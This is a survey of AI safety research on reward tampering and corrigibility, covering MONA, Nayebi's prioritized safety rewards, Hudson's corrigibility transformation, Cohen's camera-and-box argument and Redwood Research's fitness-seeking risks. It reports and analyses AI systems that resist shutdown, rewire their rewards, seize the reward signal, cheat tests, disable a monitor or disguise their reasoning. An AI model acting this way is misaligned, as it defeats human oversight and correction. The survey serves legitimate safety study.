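MONA works only if approval doesn't depend on what actually happens after the action. In a variant of the loan task, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues gave each summary to a separate, frozen model and used the result of its decision as approval. The agent quickly learned to convey nationality through the tone of the summary, because the frozen model responded to it. In the extreme case, if an overseer plays out the whole episode and approves whatever leads to a high reward, the result is ordinary reinforcement learning.

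This restriction also limits what the agent can achieve. If the overseer could foresee the consequences of every action perfectly, a MONA agent would find the best policy. If the approval reflects how well an expert would do from each position, the agent does at least as well as the expert. But it won't learn a good strategy that the overseer can't recognize as good. In its second game against Lee Sedol, the Go program AlphaGo played a move, the 37th of the game, that looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues doubt that MONA could have found it. In January 2025 they advised against using the method for the systems of the time and recommended better monitoring instead, since developers could still notice and correct most reward hacking.

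MONA also doesn't prevent single-step hacks. In the programming task, for example, the model could write a program that looks up the expected answer to each test. Designers therefore have to keep each step small enough for the overseer to judge. MONA only removes the training reward for multi-step hacks, so a model might still carry one out by accident or because of a disposition it acquired in some other way.

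Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, examined what happens when the approval itself comes from a trained model. The data released with the original paper give the results for neural networks under ordinary training and under MONA with ideal approval. Heath replaced the ideal approval with two classifiers, which estimate how likely a move is to belong to the intended behavior or to the hack, and used the difference as approval:

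| Training | Hacks | Does the task as intended |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with ideal approval | 0.0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with learned approval, best run | 0.0% | 11.9% |

Heath attributes the low figure for learned approval to insufficient training rather than to a new form of hacking. That run lasted 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiments. The absence of hacking is therefore weak evidence that learned approval is safe, because the agent had barely learned to push one box into the hole and had little chance to learn to block the camera and push in two.

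## Separate safety rewards and rewards for accepting updates

Path-specific objectives leave some effects of an action out of its reward. Designers can also add rewards for letting people correct the agent. Rewarding each shutdown would make the agent try to get itself shut down. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, instead gives deference, honesty and caution their own rewards, which together outweigh the reward for the task. Hudson (2025), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, adds a small reward for being willing to accept a new goal, whether or not anyone sends one.

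### What a single reward can't do

Nayebi's Proposition 1 concerns an agent that maximizes the discounted sum of a single stream of rewards. The action OFF shuts the agent down and leaves it with a reward of 0 forever. The action REWIRE permanently replaces all later rewards with a constant more than twice as large as any ordinary reward. The reward function also gives a positive value to some states that people consider catastrophic.

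Suppose honest work earns at most 1 per step, rewiring raises every later reward to 2.5, and each reward counts 0.9 times as much as one received a step earlier. Honest work is then worth at most 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. Rewiring is worth 0.9 × 2.5/(1 − 0.9) = 22.5 if the agent earns nothing during that step. (Nayebi's formula counts the new reward from the same step on, which gives 25.) Shutdown is worth 0, so the agent also refuses to shut down whenever it expects to earn anything by continuing. If the only way to a state where the reward is 1.25 leads through a catastrophe, the best policy takes that route.

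Nayebi concludes that no single reward function can satisfy all five criteria of Soares and colleagues in every world of this kind. The part about rewiring applies only to agents that value the rewards they will actually receive. A current-reward agent scores the future with its present function, so it places no value on a stream of 2.5s. Impatient agents may not gain from rewiring either. If each reward counts only 0.3 times as much as one a step earlier, honest work is worth up to 1.43 and rewiring only 1.07.

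### Five rewards in order of priority

Nayebi's remedy is set in a game between an assistant and a human, in which neither player sees the full state of the world. The assistant may send a message, and then it can disable the off switch and act, propose an action and wait for approval, or shut itself down. If it waits, the human either approves the action or turns the assistant off.

The assistant receives five separate rewards, called heads. The designers multiply each by a weight and add them up. If the task is worth between −1 and 1 and the low-impact head is always 0 or −1, these weights satisfy Nayebi's conditions:

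| Head | What it rewards | Weight |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Deference | +1 for waiting for approval, −1 for acting without it or shutting itself down | 7 |
| Switch access | 0 if the off switch is as likely to work as before, down to −1 if not | 5 |
| Truthfulness | +1 if everything the assistant says is true, −1 otherwise | 4 |
| Low impact | 0 if the action leaves a set of other measures unchanged, −1 if it doesn't | 3 |
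| Task | The ordinary value of the result | 1 |

An assistant that acts without approval gets at most −7 + 4 + 1 = −2. An assistant that waits gets at least 7 − 4 − 3 − 1 = −1, even if it lies, has a large impact and fails at the task. Waiting is therefore always better. Theorem 1 repeats this comparison for the other heads and shows that in a single round, every optimal assistant waits, leaves the switch working, tells the truth and has minimal impact. Among the remaining options, it picks the best one for the task. The proof doesn't depend on how rational the human is.

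The assistant still maximizes one number, the weighted sum. The negative result does not apply to it because the single-round game has no REWIRE action and no later rewards to gain by rewiring. The game's rules also guarantee that the off switch works if the assistant waits, so the theorem shows that the assistant will wait, but not that a real switch will work.

A corrigible assistant isn't necessarily useful. Nayebi gives the example of an action worth −2, a shutdown worth −1 and a human who approves everything. The assistant waits, gets approval and does harm. If the human instead shuts the assistant down whenever that is expected to be better, and shutdown does no harm on average, the expected benefit can't be negative.

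Real heads would be trained models with errors. Theorem 2 allows for an error of up to ε₁ in the total reward and a policy that falls short of the best one by up to ε₂. With the weights in the table, the probability that the assistant acts without approval, lies or has an avoidable impact is at most

(1 + 1/3 + 1) × (ε₂ + 4ε₁).

If both errors are 0.01, this is about 12%. The paper's abstract refers to mean-squared error, but ε₁ is the largest error over all possible situations. Designers can measure an average error on test data, but a low average doesn't rule out a large error in a rare case, and an optimizing assistant may seek out that case. The truthfulness head is especially hard to learn because it depends on the true state of the world, which the human can't fully see.

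### Many rounds

In the version with many rounds, the assistant maximizes the discounted sum of its rewards and can create other agents. Nayebi meets the criterion about successors by requiring these agents to inherit the same five heads.

Adding up safety rewards over time can itself give the assistant a reason to avoid shutdown. Suppose it receives 7 + 4 = 11 from the safety heads in each round when it waits and tells the truth, and nothing after a shutdown. If it expects the human to turn it off now, it could disable the switch and act. Its safety rewards for this round would then fall from 11 to −7 − 5 + 4 − 3 = −11, a loss of 22. But with a discount factor of 0.9, the later rounds would be worth 11 × 0.9/(1 − 0.9) = 99. The assistant would therefore disable the switch to keep receiving rewards for deference in later rounds.

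Theorem 3 excludes such cases by requiring that the loss from a violation in one round exceed anything the assistant could gain later. If M is the largest possible reward in a round and γ the discount factor, the safety margins must be larger than

2 × M × γ/(1 − γ).

In the example, M is 7 + 5 + 4 + 3 + 1 = 20, so with γ = 0.9 the margins must exceed 360, but the smallest is 1. Nayebi writes that larger weights can meet the requirement if γ is below 1/3, but the order of the weights makes the limit stricter. The low-impact head's margin is smaller than its weight, and the three heads above it must each have a larger weight, so M is more than four times the low-impact weight. The requirement can therefore hold only if 8γ/(1 − γ) is less than 1, which means that γ must be below 1/9, and an assistant with such a low discount factor hardly plans ahead.

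For higher discount factors, Nayebi suggests capping the rewards. A cap that is the same in every round can't help once γ reaches 1/2, because the loss in one round is at most twice the cap and the possible later gain is now at least as large. An assistant that fails the requirement may still behave well, but the theorem no longer guarantees it.

The other guarantees for many rounds are also weak. The bound on the probability of failure is multiplied by 1 + 1/γ + 1/γ² and so on, with one term for each round, so with γ = 0.1 the factor is 11,111 after five rounds. Nayebi also models gradual loss of human control as a meter that runs from 0 to 1. Even if the assistant never violates a condition, the bound allows a 96% chance that the meter rises above 0.9 within ten rounds.

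A reader of *From Barriers to Alignment to the First Formal Corrigibility Guarantees*, Nayebi's summary of his work, objected that an assistant with strict priorities would in practice attend only to the first, unless it was myopic and could predict the relevant outcomes with certainty. Nayebi replied that the four safety heads are tests of a single round, and that the best action in that round doesn't depend on the future. That would be true if the assistant considered only the current round's safety rewards, but the objective in Theorem 3 adds them up over all rounds. The reader accepted the formal scheme and said the difficulty would be building an AI with the right kind of myopia.

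### Tampering with the safety rewards

The five heads are part of the reward process, so an assistant might tamper with them too. An honest assistant in the example gets at most 7 + 4 + 1 = 12 per round, or 120 in total with γ = 0.9. Suppose REWIRE again gives two and a half times as much, or 30 per round. Even if the assistant gets the worst possible reward of −20 in the round when it rewires, its total is −20 + 0.9 × 30/(1 − 0.9) = 250. Theorem 3 doesn't cover this case because it uses the largest later reward that the original heads can give.

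Nayebi would fix the heads in the assistant's code. The February 2026 workshop version of the paper also adds a penalty to the low-impact head for changing the assistant's heads or weights, or getting people to change them. An assistant that considers only the current round would then be penalized for rewiring and gain nothing from it. But if the assistant values later rewards, a single penalty of at most 3 won't deter it from rewiring to gain 130.

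The added measure also has a drawback. It compares what happens after the agent acts with what would have happened if the agent had done nothing. On the board with the rocks and the diamond, nobody corrects the reward function unless the agent goes to the user, so the measure would penalize the visit and give the agent a reason to go around the user.

If attackers modify the assistant, its original rewards no longer protect anyone, so people would want to check the new version. Nayebi proves in Proposition 4 that no program can determine, for every agent and environment, whether the agent will ever violate the conditions. This is because, for any computer program, someone could build an agent that runs it and does something catastrophic if the program finishes. A perfect checker could then tell whether any given program finishes. This is the halting problem, which no program can solve in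 general.

This doesn't prevent people from checking a particular agent, or from checking any agent over a fixed number of steps. According to Proposition 5, a checker can efficiently check any agent over a fixed number of steps by simulating it repeatedly. But the test in the proof accepts an agent if the estimated chance of a violation is below one quarter, so it would normally accept an agent that violates the conditions in one run out of ten.

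### A free way to refuse

Hudson starts with a robot that has to cross a tile on a grid to reach its target. The tile may send a request to shut down, but pressing a button elsewhere on the grid prevents this. If the designers forbid the robot to refuse requests, it makes a detour to the button. If they reward it for each shutdown, it may keep returning to the tile until it gets a request. The designers want it to take the direct route and accept a request if one comes.

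Hudson's transformation first gives the agent a free way to refuse. Each action comes in one version that accepts updates to the agent's goal and one that refuses them. An agent that can refuse at no cost has no reason to spend time on the button. The designers then reward each action as if the agent had refused, and add a small bonus δ if it has actually chosen to accept:

new reward = Q(state, action, refuse) + δ if the agent accepts.

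Here Q is the action-value, the total reward the agent could expect under its original goal after taking the action and refusing updates.

Suppose the target is worth 10 by the direct route and 9 with the detour, and the tile requests a shutdown 90% of the time:

| Action | Value under the original goal | Reward after the transformation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Direct route, refuse | 10 | 10 |
| Direct route, accept | 1 | 10 + δ |
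| Button first, refuse | 9 | 9 |
| Button first, accept | 9 | 9 + δ |

The agent's best choice is now to take the direct route and accept. It gets the bonus for choosing to accept, not for an actual shutdown, so it gains nothing by provoking a request. Any positive δ is enough in theory, because it adds the same amount to every action that accepts.

The new goal is also myopic, and the agent receives the reward for each action after choosing the action but before carrying it out. Changing the goal afterward can't reduce this reward, so the agent has no reason to prevent the change for the sake of later rewards. The agent still takes long-term effects into account, because Q includes them.

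Myopia would not be enough if the agent could not freely refuse requests. If the designers used the ordinary action-values as immediate rewards and the agent had to accept every request, taking the direct route would give a reward of 1 and pressing the button a reward of 9. The agent would press the button for the immediate reward, even though it didn't care about its future goal. MONA uses a similar form of myopia, but its long-term estimate comes from an overseer, while Hudson's comes from the AI system's own predictions.

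Theorem 3.1 states that the transformed goal is corrigible and leads to the same actions as the original until someone requests an update. It applies to any goal that doesn't place value on which goal the agent has. The agent also has no reason to resist people who stop an action halfway through. The claim about performance requires the world to respond to the agent's actions and not to its goal, so it may fail if a trading partner can read the goal. Hudson thinks such exceptions would probably favor the corrigible agent, since people would be more willing to cooperate with it.

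Like a safely interruptible agent, this one plans as though nobody will stop it, so it doesn't prepare even for shutdowns it could foresee.

### When refusal isn't free

The transformation works only if refusing is the agent's best way to avoid an update. Suppose the agent thinks a refusal has only an 80% chance of working. Refusing on the direct route is then worth 10 × (1 − 0.9 × 0.2) = 8.2, less than the 9 for the button, so the agent goes to the button and collects the bonus there. People might also respond to a refusal by cutting the power, which would lower the value of refusing in the same way. Designers therefore have to give the agent a refusal option that people respect, and rely on the bonus to keep the agent from using it.

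Hudson adds in a footnote that the transformation doesn't deter the agent from disrupting updates when doing so carries no penalty, so designers should attach at least a small penalty to every such disruption. Even that isn't enough if the disruption has some other benefit, which is the weakness Carey found in utility indifference. *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (Holtman, 2019) describes a safety layer that an agent has an incentive to protect, though strong hostile forces could still break it.

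Hudson also lets an agent refuse, without penalty, updates to the agents it builds, and adds a penalty for creating an agent that lacks the same property. The penalty is larger than any possible gain, so it would keep an agent from leaving the stop function out of its construction machines. But the designers need a list of the actions that create agents without the property. Hudson doesn't define these actions in general and suggests that, for now, the list could consist of actions that train a neural network on an incorrigible goal.

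### Who calculates the values

Nobody can calculate Q exactly for a large task, so Hudson proposes that the network that chooses the actions also estimate their values, through a separate output called a critic. The critic can learn much of what it needs from actions that accept, because accepting and refusing lead to the same results when no update comes. To learn what happens after a refusal, it also needs some cases in which the agent refuses. Hudson suggests making the "accept" version of an action actually accept with a probability that is less than one and decreases during training.

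The critic might also try to influence which action the agent chooses, since some actions have more predictable results than others. Hudson addresses this by having two critics compete, so that neither gains from making the agent's choice easier to predict.

A more direct problem is that a critic trained on observed rewards also learns from false ones. On the board with the rocks and the diamond, flipping the diamond parameter raised the observed total from 180 to 240. If the critic learns this, the transformed agent gets 240 + δ for heading to the parameter tile. Being myopic doesn't help, because the present reward now includes the future gain from tampering. In theory, Q uses the original reward function throughout, so it wouldn't count this gain, but the paper's training algorithm uses whatever reward the agent observes. Designers would have to protect those observations or score the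 outcomes with a copy of the original function.

Theorem 4.1 does exclude some tampering by the agent itself. Even if the agent comes to care about the number it receives instead of the actions that number was meant to reward, it can't gain by changing its goal or the critic, because it receives its reward before its action takes effect. This holds only if the agent remains myopic. If it also cares about the next reward, it can use its current action to change the critic and raise that reward.

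### Grids and monitors

Hudson first tested the transformation on a grid with two shutdown tiles, each of which shuts the agent down 90% of the time unless the agent presses its button. The designers have approved only one of them as a channel for shutdowns. The agent should disable the other one and accept requests from the approved one. Hudson trained 64 agents with each method. These were the results when both tiles were active:

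| Training | Accepts the approved shutdown | Refuses it | Disables the approved tile |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 6% | 78% | 11% |
| Small reward for shutdown | 6% | 78% | 11% |
| Large reward for shutdown | 9% | 75% | 11% |
| No option to refuse | 0% | 0% | 63% |
| Corrigibility transformation | 89% | 0% | 3% |

Since the tile triggers a request only 90% of the time, 89% is close to the maximum. The agents didn't learn to return to the tile until it shut them down, though in theory the large reward should have made them do so. All of them had begun with 512 practice episodes in which they refused shutdown, which may have made acceptance harder to discover.

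In a second test, agents collected fruit, and picking certain unripe fruit triggered an update that made them collect only ripe fruit. When fruit was plentiful, agents accepted an update in 98% of runs with the transformation and 96% with a large reward for updates. When fruit was scarce, they accepted one in 95% of runs with the transformation and 74% with the large reward.

The August 2026 version of the paper also reports a test on the language models Kimi-K2.5, GPT-OSS-120B and GLM-5-Turbo. They received 64 programming problems whose tests no honest solution could pass. The prompt told them to cheat, and warned that their code wouldn't run if a monitor detected this in their reasoning. In two of the three conditions, they could disable the monitor by writing a file:

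| Average of the three models | Can't disable the monitor | Can disable it | Can disable it, with the transformed goal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cheats successfully | 91.7% | 87.0% | 92.2% |
| Disables the monitor | 0% | 73.4% | 1.0% |
| Tries to disguise its reasoning | 16.2% | 17.3% | 0.1% |

This is weak evidence for the transformation. In the last condition, the prompt told the models to act as though they would disable the monitor, but not to disable it, and they may simply have followed that instruction. Hudson didn't train them on transformed rewards or show that they would respond to such rewards in the same way. The models also cheated as often as before, which is expected because the method leaves the original task unchanged.

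### Whether training would produce this goal

Hudson expects training on transformed rewards to produce corrigible behavior even in a system that doesn't really pursue a goal, because the training always rewards accepting an update more than refusing it. Hudson also thinks myopia is as reasonable a default assumption as long-term goals, but makes no firm claim about what neural networks will learn.

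The training data may not determine whether a system learns the original goal or the transformed one. Until someone requests an update, both goals favor the same actions, apart from the choice to accept. A system could therefore learn the original long-term goal and a habit of accepting updates. It would pass the same tests as a system with the transformed goal, but it might give up the habit if an update threatened something it valued highly.

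In an interview with Robert Wiblin, Max Harms proposes training an AI to be corrigible and nothing else, because any other goal may give it a reason to resist shutdown. Hudson's transformation is supposed to remove that reason while keeping the other goal. Whether it would do so in practice depends on what the trained system ends up pursuing.

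## Whether a trained agent pursues its reward at all

The corrigibility transformation, corrective payments, and current-reward optimization all start from a goal the designers wrote down. But most AI systems get whatever goals they have from training. Training strengthens behavior that earned reward, and the resulting system might pursue the reward, the task the designers had in mind, or something else that happened to coincide with both during training.

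Everitt and colleagues prove their claims for agents that optimize a given objective, but leave open what a trained network learns to pursue. If a network doesn't pursue reward, it has no incentive to tamper for the sake of reward, so a method that removes this incentive changes nothing. Researchers disagree about how likely trained networks are to pursue reward.

### The box and the camera

*Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) argues that a sufficiently advanced agent will try to control its reward signal. The paper imagines a magic box that displays how good the world is, as a number between 0 and 1. The number is always right, which sets aside the problem of writing a good reward function. The designers point a camera at the box, and a program reads the number from the image and gives it to the agent as its reward. Nobody can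 give the agent a complete model of the real world, so it has to learn how its actions affect the number.

In the Hear This Idea podcast interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, Cohen describes an agent that receives its reward through a camera pointed at a number on a box. He explains that two models fit everything the agent has seen. The reward is the number on the box in the distal model and the number the camera records in the proximal model. Both predict the same rewards as long as nothing comes between the box and the camera.

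The agent can test the distal model against the proximal model by holding a piece of paper with a 1 on it in front of the camera. If the box shows 0.6, the distal model predicts a reward of 0.6 and the proximal model predicts 1. The agent receives 1, so it drops the distal model. It now has a reason to keep the paper there and to stop anyone from removing it. Cohen and colleagues describe this as confusing a message with what it refers to. The designers send a reward to indicate that something about the world is satisfactory, but the agent may conclude that sending the reward was what satisfied them, and no observation can refute this.

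The designers could try to teach the agent that such tests don't count, for example by pressing a button that marks the reward as invalid. But the agent can then adopt a slightly longer proximal model, in which the reward is the number the camera records unless someone presses the button. Cohen would like researchers to study whether enough steps like this could make the proximal model too complicated for the agent to consider.

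The argument has six assumptions:

| | Assumption | What it contributes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | A sufficiently advanced agent forms hypotheses about its unknown environment at least as well as a human | The agent thinks of both models |
| 2 | An advanced agent that plans under uncertainty probably understands the costs and benefits of learning, and acts rationally on them | It sees that a test may be worthwhile |
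| 3 | It probably has no large built-in bias toward the distal model over the proximal one | It takes both models seriously |
| 4 | A test costs little according to both models | It runs the test |
| 5 | If no conceivable theoretical argument rules out an achievement, an agent with a rich enough choice of actions can probably manage it | Some way to secure the signal exists |
| 6 | A sufficiently advanced agent can probably beat a suboptimal one at a game, if winning is possible | People can't prevent it |

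The first four assumptions imply that the agent will interfere with its reward, and the last two imply that this would be catastrophic. Cohen and his coauthors explain in an article for the online magazine The Decoder that the agent can always use more energy to protect the camera against asteroids, cosmic rays or people, and so competes with humanity for all the energy on Earth. Cohen doesn't expect a milder version of this from weaker agents. An agent that can't take control would expect people to switch it off if it did anything that looked bad, so interfering would be a poor way to earn reward over the long run.

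A small calculation shows how assumptions 3 and 4 work. Suppose honest work earns 0.6 a step, control of the signal would earn 1 a step if the proximal model is right, and a test costs one step's reward. An agent that gives the proximal model a probability of 10% and plans for N steps expects 0.6 × N without a test. With a test, it expects

(N − 1) × (0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 1) = 0.64 × (N − 1).

The test is worth running if N is greater than 16. If the agent gives the proximal model a probability of only 1%, N has to be greater than 151, and at one in a billion, greater than about 1.5 billion. An agent with a strong enough bias or a short enough horizon therefore never runs the test.

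Cohen expects assumption 3 to fail for an agent that has only played chess, because a model in which winning brings reward is much simpler than one that also contains the Earth, a computer that simulates chess, and a memory cell that records the result. But an agent that does useful work in the real world has to understand computers and cameras anyway, so the proximal model adds little complexity. Cohen's deliberately optimistic estimate was a 25% chance that the assumption fails for at least 35% of very advanced agents whose developers take no precautions against the problem, and a 3% chance that it fails for at least 90% of them.

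### Designs that avoid the argument

Cohen recommends looking for designs that break at least one assumption. He discusses five approaches:

| Approach | How it might avoid the argument | Cohen's concern |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Myopia | A test takes up too much of the short period the agent cares about | The agent may be able to extend the period |
| Imitation of humans | The agent predicts what a person would do and has no reward to maximize | It stays near human ability |
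| Quantilization | The agent chooses only among things a person might do | An uncertain imitator lets too much through |
| Risk aversion | The agent avoids new kinds of action that might go badly | It needs a human mentor to help it explore |
| Inverse reinforcement learning | The agent infers a goal from human actions instead of receiving a reward | It faces the same ambiguity about those actions |

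A myopic agent might care only about rewards within the next hour, until a timer goes off. If it could break the timer within an hour and a half, its period might never end. Designers therefore have to consider how long the agent would take to break the timer as well as how long it would take to seize power. Cohen also proposes sealing the agent in a room with the person who rewards it, and ending the period before the door opens. This targets assumption 5, because no action the agent takes during the period would then affect anything outside the room.

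The quantilizer Cohen describes imitates a person, but picks only from the best small fraction of what that person might do. Suppose that fraction is one trillionth. The imitator may give an action a probability of one in a million only because it can't rule the action out. If that action has the highest expected reward, its probability is large enough to fill the whole fraction, so the quantilizer always takes it. Cohen suggests an imitator that gives probability only to actions it is confident a person would take, and asks for more demonstrations when it isn't sure.

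A risk-averse agent keeps a set of models that fit its past observations reasonably well and judges each plan by whichever model predicts the worst result. For a plan unlike anything the agent has seen, some model will predict a bad result. When every plan looks bad, the agent asks a mentor to act. Cohen designed an idealized agent of this kind that eventually gets at least as much reward as its mentor. He thinks it could probably do better than humans, but isn't sure by how much.

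Inverse reinforcement learning doesn't clearly break any assumption. An agent that learns from recordings of human behavior might conclude that people acted to help each other. But their actions also reliably led to recordings ending up in the agent's computer. If the agent concludes that this was their goal, it has a motive to seize the computer and keep entering human-like actions. Cohen thinks such an agent may be somewhat more likely than a reward-based agent to dismiss this explanation.

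### Reward as a cause of change

Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, argued in 2022 that a trained agent generally does not optimize its reward. He was mainly considering policy gradient methods such as PPO, which adjust the policy directly without a model of the world. He defined a reward optimizer as an agent that reliably chooses reward when it must choose between getting reward and completing the task.

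In Turner's example, a person trains a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts trash in a can. When the reward arrives, the robot's network is processing trash and cans, so the update strengthens the parts of the network that recognize trash and grab it. This works even if the robot has no idea of reward. Turner therefore sees reward as something that changes the agent, much as a training schedule does, rather than as a statement of what the agent should value.

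Later, the robot may learn what the button does. It can then predict that pressing the button would strengthen its tendency to press buttons, and that it would put away less trash as a result. If it values putting away trash, it has a reason to leave the button alone. Similarly, a person may avoid a drug because they expect to enjoy it so much that it would change what they want.

This depends on the robot learning to value trash collection before it has pressed the button. In a policy gradient method, an action the agent never takes never earns a reward, so no update strengthens it directly. If an agent on the board with the rocks and the diamond steps on a parameter tile by accident in one episode out of a million, the chance that it does so at all in 10,000 episodes is about 1%. But an agent that often touches the tile early in training may learn to do so for the reward, as the agents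 in REALab did with the blocks that encoded their score. Turner proposes keeping the button out of reach until the agent can foresee what pressing it would do.

Some theorems seem to support the opposite view. They prove that some learning algorithms end up with the policy that earns the most reward, so an agent trained with one of them would learn to tamper if tampering earned the most. Turner replies that these theorems require the agent to keep trying every action. An agent that did this in the real world would soon destroy itself, so the theorems don't describe agents that people could use in practice.

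Another argument for reward optimization is that training selects agents that earn a lot of reward, so these agents will probably want reward. Turner objects that the same reasoning would predict that people make passing on their genes their goal, since evolution selected them for it, but most people don't. Selecting for reward also selects for everything that goes along with it. If an agent earns reward exactly when it reaches a certain object, and this is the only red object around, training selects equally for seeking reward, seeking that object and seeking red things.

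Turner accepts that some people care about reward for its own sake and that AI agents might do so as a secondary goal. He also excludes from his claim AIXI, an idealized agent defined to maximize reward. He has since withdrawn one argument, that an agent early in training has no thoughts about reward for an update to strengthen, because language models are trained on text about reward before their reinforcement learning begins. He therefore considers reward optimization more likely than he did in 2022, but still predicts that ordinary reinforcement learning won't produce it spontaneously. To prove him wrong, a system would have to try to influence the reward signal itself and, more than 70% of the time across many kinds of task, choose a higher signal over completing the task. A program that passes its tests by storing the expected answers wouldn't count, since he regards this as specification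 gaming.

### Where the two sides disagree

Cohen replied with the example of an agent that plays a series of unfamiliar video games, 50 times each. To do well, it has to find out in the first few rounds of each game what raises the score and then do that. He concludes that nobody can design an agent that earns a lot of reward in many different settings unless the agent is trying to. Turner and his collaborator Quintin Pope answered that people play new games in the same way, using what they already know about how games work. Cohen thinks this makes no difference, because an agent that takes its score as evidence of success and pursues success is deliberately maximizing its score.

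A commenter objected that a player may not want a high score that comes from cheating. This player behaves like a reward maximizer only if "reward" means the score they would have had without cheating. Another commenter pointed out that a monk can know narcotics would feel more rewarding than meditation and still refuse them. Cohen answered that an agent's deeper reasons don't matter, just as we don't need to know why a man tried to enter the White House to predict what would happen to him. But an agent's reasons do affect whether it cheats, because a player who wants to be good at the game has no reason to cheat by putting a paper in front of the camera.

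The two sides also draw different lessons from human beings. Cohen thinks people don't devote their lives to stimulating their reward circuits because many of their desires are innate and didn't come from reward learning. Evolution is slow and can only test behavior on real lives, and it hasn't had time to adapt people to sperm banks, for instance. A learning algorithm with a model of the world could train an agent on simulated situations in which the usual substitutes for reward fail. This is a good reply to the example of the red object, because the algorithm could simulate the object in another color. But it would also have to predict the reward in each simulated situation, so the result depends on whether it predicts with the distal or the proximal model.

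Some of the dispute is about words. Cohen allows that an agent may be so biased toward the distal model that it never questions that model. He would say the agent believes reward comes from winning at chess, and he considers this equivalent to others' description that it just wants to win at chess. The rest of the dispute is about whether a capable agent keeps treating reward as evidence about what its goal is. Cohen thinks it has to, at least for some difficult tasks. His critics think it can learn everything about how rewards are produced while its goal stays fixed.

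An agent may interfere with the reward process whether or not it pursues reward. In Cohen's argument, the agent does so because it wants the reward signal. Pope expects that an AI without that goal would probably still want to control the reward button, if only to prevent updates to its values that it wouldn't endorse.

### Agents that never stop learning

*Two notions of a goal* adds that training and acting are separate only in an agent whose training ends. After that, the agent acts but no longer learns from reward. In an agent that learns continually, as people do, both happen at once.

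Steven Byrnes, another alignment researcher, examined this second case in 2025 in response to David Silver and Richard Sutton, who expect future AI agents to learn mainly from their own experience. Byrnes considers agents that plan with a model of the world and judge their plans by a learned value function. The reward function corrects the value function only after the agent has acted, so the two can disagree about anything the agent hasn't tried.

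Suppose the value function assigns a value of −5 to seizing the reward button, but doing so would bring a reward of 10. As long as the agent leaves the button alone, the estimate stays at −5. If the agent seizes the button twice by accident, and each time the estimate moves 30% of the way toward 10, the estimate rises first to −0.5 and then to 2.65, which gives the agent a motive to seize the button again.

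Byrnes thinks continual learning usually corrects such disagreements in favor of the reward function. He points to ice cream, video games and social media. Someone who studied human behavior 100,000 years ago wouldn't have predicted them, but they all strongly trigger people's innate reward system. On his account, a capable agent that keeps learning will also tend to discover what its reward function rewards, whether or not the designers intended it.

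Byrnes makes two exceptions. One is an action that can't be undone, such as the agent editing its reward function or copying itself. The other is a situation the agent deliberately avoids, so that the reward function can't correct it. People do this when they avoid an addictive drug. Some go further and take a medication such as naltrexone, which Byrnes describes as editing their reward function to agree with their value function. This may be wise for a person, but if an AI agent did the same, its designer could no longer rely on the reward function to correct it, even though the agent wasn't trying to get more reward.

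Silver and Sutton have built impressive agents without solving either problem. Byrnes attributes their success to ordinary debugging, in which programmers notice unwanted behavior and change the reward function or the environment. He expects this to keep working for some time, but to fail once an agent can plan well enough to treat its programmers' corrections as another obstacle.

### Seeking a high score or selection

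Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* (2026) considers a broader set of motives, which it calls fitness-seeking. These are misaligned motives that center on doing well in training and evaluations. One system might want a high reward in its current episode, another might want training to reinforce each of its actions, and a third might want its developers to choose it for deployment, whatever reward it gets. Such motives may also be only part of what drives an otherwise harmless system.

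The analysis compares these systems with schemers, which hide a long-term goal until they can seize enough power to achieve it. Fitness-seekers are safer in several ways. People can often give them what they want without giving up much. A system that cares only about its own episode has little reason to cooperate with its other copies, and might report them for a reward. It also has to act before the episode ends, so developers will probably notice some of its misbehavior early on.

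But these systems could still cause a catastrophe in four ways:

| Route | What happens |
| --- | --- |
| Potemkin work | The AI does well only where someone can check, so safety research looks better than it is |
| Instability | One copy acquires an ambitious long-term goal during deployment and passes it to others |
| Manipulation | Another AI or a person buys the system's help by offering what it wants |
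| Outcome enforcement | A very capable AI takes control to make sure it gets what it wants |

The fourth route leads to the same result as Cohen's argument. Redwood Research expects this route to matter mainly for much more capable systems, and the first route to be a substantial risk already. It calls its analysis speculative but cites real misbehavior, such as writing the expected test answers into a program.

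One of its suggestions is to give an AI most of what it wants as long as it appears to behave well, so that it has less to gain from rebelling. Cohen's agent would be hard to satisfy, because it would use spare resources to reduce even a one-in-a-million chance of losing its reward to one in ten million. The offer therefore works only if the AI doesn't care about such small gains, or thinks rebelling is more likely to lose the reward than to secure it.

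Redwood Research also recommends that developers describe the reward function honestly in a trusted part of the prompt. A reward-seeking system that has learned to believe these descriptions could switch to a new task without further training. If developers lied about the reward after training, a system that learned from experience would probably find out and stop trusting them.

### What follows for the formal separations

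If Cohen is right, designers need a way to separate an agent from its reward process, but he thinks most existing methods miss the main problem. He calls reward function tampering a phantom problem for an agent that plans with a model of the world and already has its reward function. Such an agent doesn't have to model the function as part of the world, so it never considers changing the function. It may still falsify the function's inputs, and Cohen rejects the existing solution to this because it requires an accurate model of the environment, which nobody can write for the real world.

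He also doubts that indifference to an off switch gives much protection. An indifferent agent has no reason to disable the switch, but before anyone notices a problem, it could start a helper program that would keep securing its reward even after the original agent was switched off.

Cohen is more hopeful about a version of the counterfactual agent that infers which rewards it would have seen if it had followed a known safe policy. The safe policy never covers the camera, so these rewards can't show whether the distal or the proximal model is right, and the agent has no reason to run the test. It remains uncertain and maximizes the average of the rewards the two models predict, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose it gives the proximal model a probability of 30%, and honest work would bring the box to 0.8. If covering the camera with a 1 diverts enough resources to lower the box to 0.78,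 the agent expects 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.78 = 0.846, so it covers the camera. It still spends most of its effort on the world, whereas an agent that had run the test would no longer care about the box.

Turner's view makes many of the separations look unnecessary. He advises researchers to ask what kind of thinking training strengthens, instead of looking for objectives that are safe to maximize. For example, on the board, the right corrective reward for visiting the user makes both routes equally rewarding, so training favors neither. But if the trained agent values rocks rather than reward, the corrective reward gives it no reason to accept a correction that would make it gather the diamond.

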